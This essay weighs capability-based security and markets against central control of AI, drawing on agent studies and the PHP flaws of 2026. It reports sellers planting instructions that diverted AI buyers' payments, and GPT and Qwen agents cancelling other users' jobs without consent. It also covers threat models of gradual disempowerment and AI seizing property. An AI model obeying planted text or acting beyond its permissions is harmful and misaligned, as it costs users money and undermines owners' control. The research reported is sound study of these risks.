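By March 2026, a standards group had decided to use capabilities in its specification for how AI agents delegate permissions, according to *Comparing capability systems*, Karp's (2026) message to a mailing list of specialists. The group needs a method that works across networks, between agents with different owners, which rules out capabilities that exist only inside one machine. One option is a random token too long to guess. To pass on a weaker version, the holder exchanges the token for a new one. Another option is a signed certificate, which the holder can narrow and pass on while offline. Karp expected the group to choose certificates, but the group wanted a strong justification first.

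Caretakers would work with any of these systems, but Karp was concerned about their cost, speed and reliability. AI agents also plan as they go, so nobody knows in advance which caretakers they will need. Karp thought an agent might be able to write its own, but the firm would then depend on the agent to restrict what it delegates.

People make mistakes when they delegate, too. Karp recalled a document editor by Marc Stiegler in which the "share" button passed on whatever access the user had open. Users who were editing gave away editing rights by accident. The solution was an extra click, which Karp found annoying.

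Miller answered Karp with a list of capability systems that starts in 1965. The list includes seL4, the operating-system core that Heiser had presented at Foresight, and Endo, the JavaScript system that Agoric uses. Karp's group was still comparing designs, so its work couldn't yet show how much harm capabilities prevent when AI agents use them.

### Miller's warning and the PHP flaws

According to King's summary, Miller warned in 2021 that automated AI hacking tools would soon test every system constantly. He called the world's software "insecurable" and blamed markets that reward functionality but not security.

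In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, released fixes for two critical flaws. Either could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found one of them in August, using an OpenAI model in an audit that OpenAI funded. Google's Wiz team found both independently some weeks later, using Google and OpenAI models. The flaws were more than a decade old, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026). Researchers had noticed several worrying bugs in 2024, but these stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them.

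Much of this fits Miller's diagnosis. Whittaker says that PHP is badly underfunded, that bug reports are increasing while the number of contributors stays about the same, and that large companies don't pay their share. An OpenAI statement on cyberdefence lists "excessive permissions" among the causes of weak security, the same fault that Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro described in 2005.

But the audits were less automatic than the hacking Miller had predicted. Calif considered its knowledge of PHP's history more important than the model. Defenders also did fairly well. Amazon saw attempted attacks from 17 October, four days before the fixes came out. But Greig (2026) reported on 23 October that dozens of experts knew of none that had succeeded (*Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*). SC Media UK later reported confirmed exploitation (*PHP2Shell exploitation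 confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). Whittaker credits the maintainers with getting the fixes to the biggest web hosts before announcing the details.

The flaws also show how a weakness in a lower layer can undermine capabilities. Both were errors in how PHP handles memory. PHP (2026) warned of a demonstrated attack that worked before any of a website's own code had run, so limits in that code would not have stopped it. Object capabilities are unforgeable only while the language beneath them protects its memory, so a similar flaw under Zoe could let an attacker bypass its checks.

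The PHP flaws therefore support Miller's view that the infrastructure is weak, but they don't show whether his remedy, least authority, works. It might have limited what an intruder could reach after breaking in. Testing this would require comparing similar servers under the same attack, some with narrow permissions and some without.

People responded mostly with patches and more auditing, and OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidise access to its cybersecurity programme for defenders with few resources. As Peterson, Miller and Duettmann had predicted, people fell back on familiar methods, but this time the methods largely worked.

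## The case for central control and the points in dispute

"Central control" of AI can mean putting one AI with good goals in charge of the world, having a single state or international project build advanced AI, or making many developers follow the same binding public rules. Public rules are much easier to combine with markets than a ruling AI is, so each proposal should be assessed separately.

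### The arguments for central control

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk quoted in the Foresight Institute's book, describes the aim as building superintelligences that want what is good for intelligent life over the long run. Such an AI would look after people even if they had nothing to sell, and it could stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. But its makers would have to get its goals right before it took power, because nobody could overrule it later.

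The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the main argument for a strong world authority in a 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been fairly harmless, but a black ball would by default destroy the civilization that drew it. In one of his examples, quoted in Hanson's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Bostrom's hypothesis is that some level of technology will almost certainly bring devastation unless governments become much better at preventive policing and global governance. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade, according to *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*.

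The danger grows with the number of people who can do the damage. If 1,000 groups could each build such a weapon, and each had a 0.1 per cent chance of using it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63 per cent. The same calculation is an argument for having one AI project rather than a thousand.

Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, according to *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*. Hanson doubts that technology is moving toward the vulnerable world Bostrom describes and warns against relying too much on governance. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann accept that someone must be able to stop an actor who would cause a catastrophe, which is the purpose of their "active shield". They disagree with Bostrom mostly about who should control the force used to do this.

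The case for public rules starts from the danger that people will gradually lose their influence over society's main systems. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without a sudden takeover or a hostile AI, just because present trends and incentives continue. If a firm keeps a person in charge of every large purchase, a rival that leaves purchasing to AI may be faster and cheaper, and the firm then has to copy it or lose customers. Every contract involved is voluntary, and better computer security would not change the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want international coordination and comprehensive regulation. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that the scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence.

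### Would people keep their place among stronger AI systems?

A reader commenting on the online version of the book's AI chapter thought people would end up like orangutans. The reader wrote that voluntary interaction has been great for humans, but that orangutans contribute nothing to human society, even though they can do things humans can't.

Duettmann, Peterson and Miller appeal to comparative advantage. Someone who is worse at everything can still gain by specialising and trading. Suppose a person and an AI can each spend a day making either meals or designs:

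| | Meals in a day | Designs in a day | Designs given up per meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| AI | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |

The AI is better at making both meals and designs, but it gives up ten designs for each meal it makes, while the person gives up only one. If they trade at five designs a meal, the person can make four meals, trade two, and end the day with two meals and ten designs. Without trade, the person would have had two meals and two designs. The AI gives ten designs for two meals, instead of the twenty it would have given up to make them itself.

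The AI therefore gains only ten designs. If finding, instructing and checking the person takes more effort than producing ten designs, the AI has no reason to trade, which leaves the person in roughly the orangutan's position.

Trade can also continue while the person goes hungry. Say they need two meals a day and rent the plot where they grow their food. The AI could put computers on the plot and make 60 extra designs a day. The person's whole daily output is worth at most 40 designs, so the AI can outbid them. Without the plot, the person can make only one meal or one design a day. They still gain from trade, but at any price between one and ten designs a meal, a day's work gets them at most one meal. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which people lose paid work to AI and can't afford basic needs.

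If the person owned the plot and rented it to the AI for 30 designs a day, they could buy three meals a day even if the AI charged its full cost of ten designs each. This is the attraction of Peterson and colleagues' plan to give people capital. But if the AI could seize the plot and hold it at a cost of 20 designs a day, it would gain 40 designs a day from theft and only 30 from renting. The AI gains more from theft whenever theft costs less than the rent, and comparative advantage does not raise the cost of theft.

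The orangutan objection therefore shows that comparative advantage does not guarantee that people will do well, but those with property and reliable security still could. Income data would show how much this matters, especially for people without capital as AI becomes better at nearly all paid work. Testing whether property would be secure requires having much stronger AI systems try to take it from weaker owners.

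### Does consent protect people who misjudge their interests?

The same reader pointed out that people make systematic mistakes, so a deal they accept may still be bad for them. Someone could try to screen out the bad deals, but a system that could identify them would already solve key parts of the alignment problem, which advocates of voluntary cooperation had hoped to avoid.

Duettmann, Peterson and Miller judge a deal by each party's own standards, so nobody has to decide what is good for anyone else. They imagine that each person will have an AI assistant that knows their goals and negotiates for them. But Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare getting an assistant to understand its user to writing a contract that covers every possible event, which is generally not feasible.

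According to Hadfield and Koh, an AI assistant's mistakes when buying for a user can leave the user with the wrong goods. They may also stop prices from reflecting what people want, which would undermine Hayek's argument for markets. The effect on prices disappears if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and cancel out, but copies of the same AI model may well make the same mistakes.

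Some people will also have better assistants than others. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals. They suggest giving every user the same amount of a special currency that their agents could use to bid for shared resources, but admit that a more capable agent might still bid more cleverly.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested how easily sellers could mislead AI buyers. In a simulated market built at Microsoft, some agents shopped for customers while others represented restaurants or contractors. Dishonest sellers invented awards and reviews, warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or planted text that looked like instructions to the buyer's AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. GPT-4o and two smaller open models did much worse, and planted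 instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest seller. The stronger buyers' results are encouraging, but the sellers used fixed tricks, and a seller more capable than the buyer could adapt its approach.

Consent therefore does bring back the alignment problem, but divides it into smaller problems. If an assistant orders the wrong lunch, its user loses the price of the meal and can replace the assistant, whereas nobody could replace an AI that ruled the world. A long-term experiment could test how well this protection holds as the stakes rise. People would negotiate with increasingly capable AI sellers, some with an assistant and some without, and say months later whether they would make the same deal again. If regret rose with the seller's ability even among people with good assistants, consent alone would not be enough.

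### Would power stay dispersed, and who would enforce contracts?

Hadfield and Koh explain why AI could remove the limits that stop human firms from growing indefinitely. People can pass on only part of what they know, and employees may shirk. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and a firm can copy an improvement to all of them. They also generate training data as they work, so the firm with the most agents may improve fastest. In a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, falling organisational costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few large firms that operate across many industries.

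Separate ownership might not preserve competition. Hadfield and Koh cite evidence that independent pricing algorithms kept prices above the competitive level in laboratory studies and at German petrol stations.

Duettmann, Peterson and Miller expect decentralized systems to have an edge on specialised problems, because they can reward whoever has the local knowledge. They cite Bitcoin, which attracted more computing power than any other system by paying contributors. Encryption could also help smaller firms pool their resources. For example, Alice could send Bob an encrypted AI model, and Bob could train it on his data without seeing how it works or giving her the data. They acknowledge that such methods are still too expensive for large-scale use. Bitcoin is good evidence that payments can attract computing power, but not that scattered computers can train a leading AI model.

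Even if power stays dispersed, someone has to enforce contracts. Software can enforce them for electronic rights, but a firm that receives faulty printer cartridges needs somewhere to take its complaint. Hadfield and Koh argue that voluntary trade already depends on property, contract and agency law, and that these laws require a legal identity that AI agents lack. One solution is to register each agent to a person or company that answers for its actions, although courts rarely hold people liable for what they could not foresee. Another is to make agents legal persons with assets that a court could seize. Markets may also need records of agents' past conduct, and licences for agents that work in fields such as law or finance.

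Tomašev and colleagues see no conflict between markets and central oversight. They propose signed digital credentials that certify an agent's record, and proof that an account belongs to a real, unique person, so that one user can't pose as many. Regulators could revoke credentials and exclude agents that break the rules. Since agents trade too fast for people to follow, other AI agents would have to help supervise them. Tomašev and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably helped to cut the value of shares by about $1 trillion within minutes.

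Binding public rules therefore look more like part of the market proposal than an alternative to it. But neither paper tests whether regulators could discipline a company that had become more powerful than they were. The real test of enforcement will be whether regulators can suspend a dominant company's agents when it breaks the rules. If the largest AI companies' share of computing power and revenue keeps rising as agents take over more business, keeping power dispersed will probably require legal limits on company size.

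### Do separately owned agents cooperate well?

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a "coordinator", a single AI agent that serves a group of users, with a team in which each user has their own agent. It used 77 scenarios across four settings, usually running each scenario 20 times. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the units in which AI companies bill for text. In one of these scenarios, the researchers' jobs need 288 million tokens but the budget is 100 million. One researcher, Nadia, needs her results for an executive review on Monday, while another, Rosa, has a job that can wait until Friday.

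With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, coordinators achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value in this setting, compared with 30 per cent for teams whose agents could exchange messages. The gap was smaller when four programmers' agents competed to add code to a shared project before a deadline, with coordinators achieving 92 per cent and teams 81 per cent. At a fully booked clinic, coordinators found room for 84 per cent of urgent patients without leaving anyone else unbooked, and teams managed 71 per cent. When personal assistants arranged group orders and trips, coordinators honoured one user's special request about twice as often as teams did.

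Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Some agents also interfered with other users' jobs, because the system let anyone cancel any job without checking who owned it. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank these jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

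Object capabilities would prevent this interference, because each agent would hold references only to its own jobs. But preventing it might not improve the group's result. Runs with interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, perhaps because the agents were cutting less valuable jobs. To get the same benefit by consent, the agents would need a way to trade.

Adding a leader to the token-budget teams raised their scores at every team size, even when the leader could only give advice. But other remedies did not require a leader. In the programming setting, Opus 5 agents did about as well when they knew the release manager's order of priorities. Three extra rules raised the clinic teams' success from 71 to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's original score. For personal assistants, 73 per cent of failed Opus 5 runs succeeded when a software check made agents read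 their messages before paying, compared with 46 per cent when the researchers just ran them again.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an even simpler remedy. Giving each of nine agents a different number raised the average number of completed jobs from 6.0 to 7.25 out of eight with one model, and from 5.0 to 7.25 with another. A third model's choices did not change.

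These remedies fit the Foresight authors' preference for general rules over a central planner. The comparison also favoured the coordinator, at least in the token-budget setting, where its opening instructions included every user's needs. A real planner would have to collect that information, which is the difficulty Hayek described. But missing knowledge doesn't fully explain the teams' failures. In 80 per cent of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed clinic patients whose details had arrived over several calls, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end.

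Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied agents with a shared goal, which makes their teams more like a firm than a market. A manager agent and eight programmer agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' software caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's software did. The same model's gap was only 3 points in a second task, which was to recommend news without spreading misinformation.

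In the sepsis task, agents tended to stick to their own part of the program. Teams tested the whole program less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix it. These habits statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead who could change any file. This complicates the case for least authority, because an agent that can reach only its own module can't repair anyone else's. Someone needs wider powers, although a firm can grant them by contract without a world authority.

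Bansal and colleagues found a different weakness in their simulated market. Buyers accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, which gave the fastest seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Competition on price and quality depends on buyers comparing offers, which these buyers mostly failed to do. Some models still came close to the best possible result for customers when the system showed buyers the three best matches. When buyers saw 100 search results instead of three, customers' gains fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

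The best evidence on contracts comes from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which had six AI models play four games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off. In the simplest game, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0, so a player always scores one point more by defecting. If a contract makes a lone defector give the other player 2 points, a player instead scores one point more by cooperating, whatever the other does.

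The agents proposed contracts and voted on which to use. On a scale where 0 per cent means that everyone defects and 100 per cent that everyone cooperates, contracts raised the average result from 7 to 80 per cent. Letting a mediator choose the players' moves gave 70 per cent, and repeated play with the same partner gave 59 per cent. Reputation, one of Miller and Tulloh's six methods, gave only 23 to 32 per cent. However, the game enforced every contract perfectly, so the agents could not cheat on payment or attack the system.

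The four studies leave a gap where Tulloh and Miller's tools would go:

| Study | Whom the agents served | Enforceable contracts | Limits on agents' powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paliskara and colleagues | Different users | None | In some runs, only the leader could change jobs |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | One shared goal | None | The manager could not edit code |
| Bansal and colleagues | Separate customers and businesses | Payment for accepted offers, but no refunds | Only buyers could search and pay |
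| Tewolde and colleagues | Themselves | Yes, with perfect enforcement | None beyond the rules of the game |

The token-budget setting would be a good place to test contracts and capabilities together. Each of the four researchers would start with 25 million tokens, and each agent could change only its own jobs. Agents could trade tokens through an escrow program. Rosa's job needs about 90 million tokens and isn't urgent, so her agent could sell its share to Nadia's in return for tokens on a later night. If such teams matched the coordinator, even when some agents were much more capable than others, the poor results of today's teams would be weak evidence against the market approach. If they still wasted much of the budget, secure property and contracts would not be enough to make separately owned agents cooperate well.
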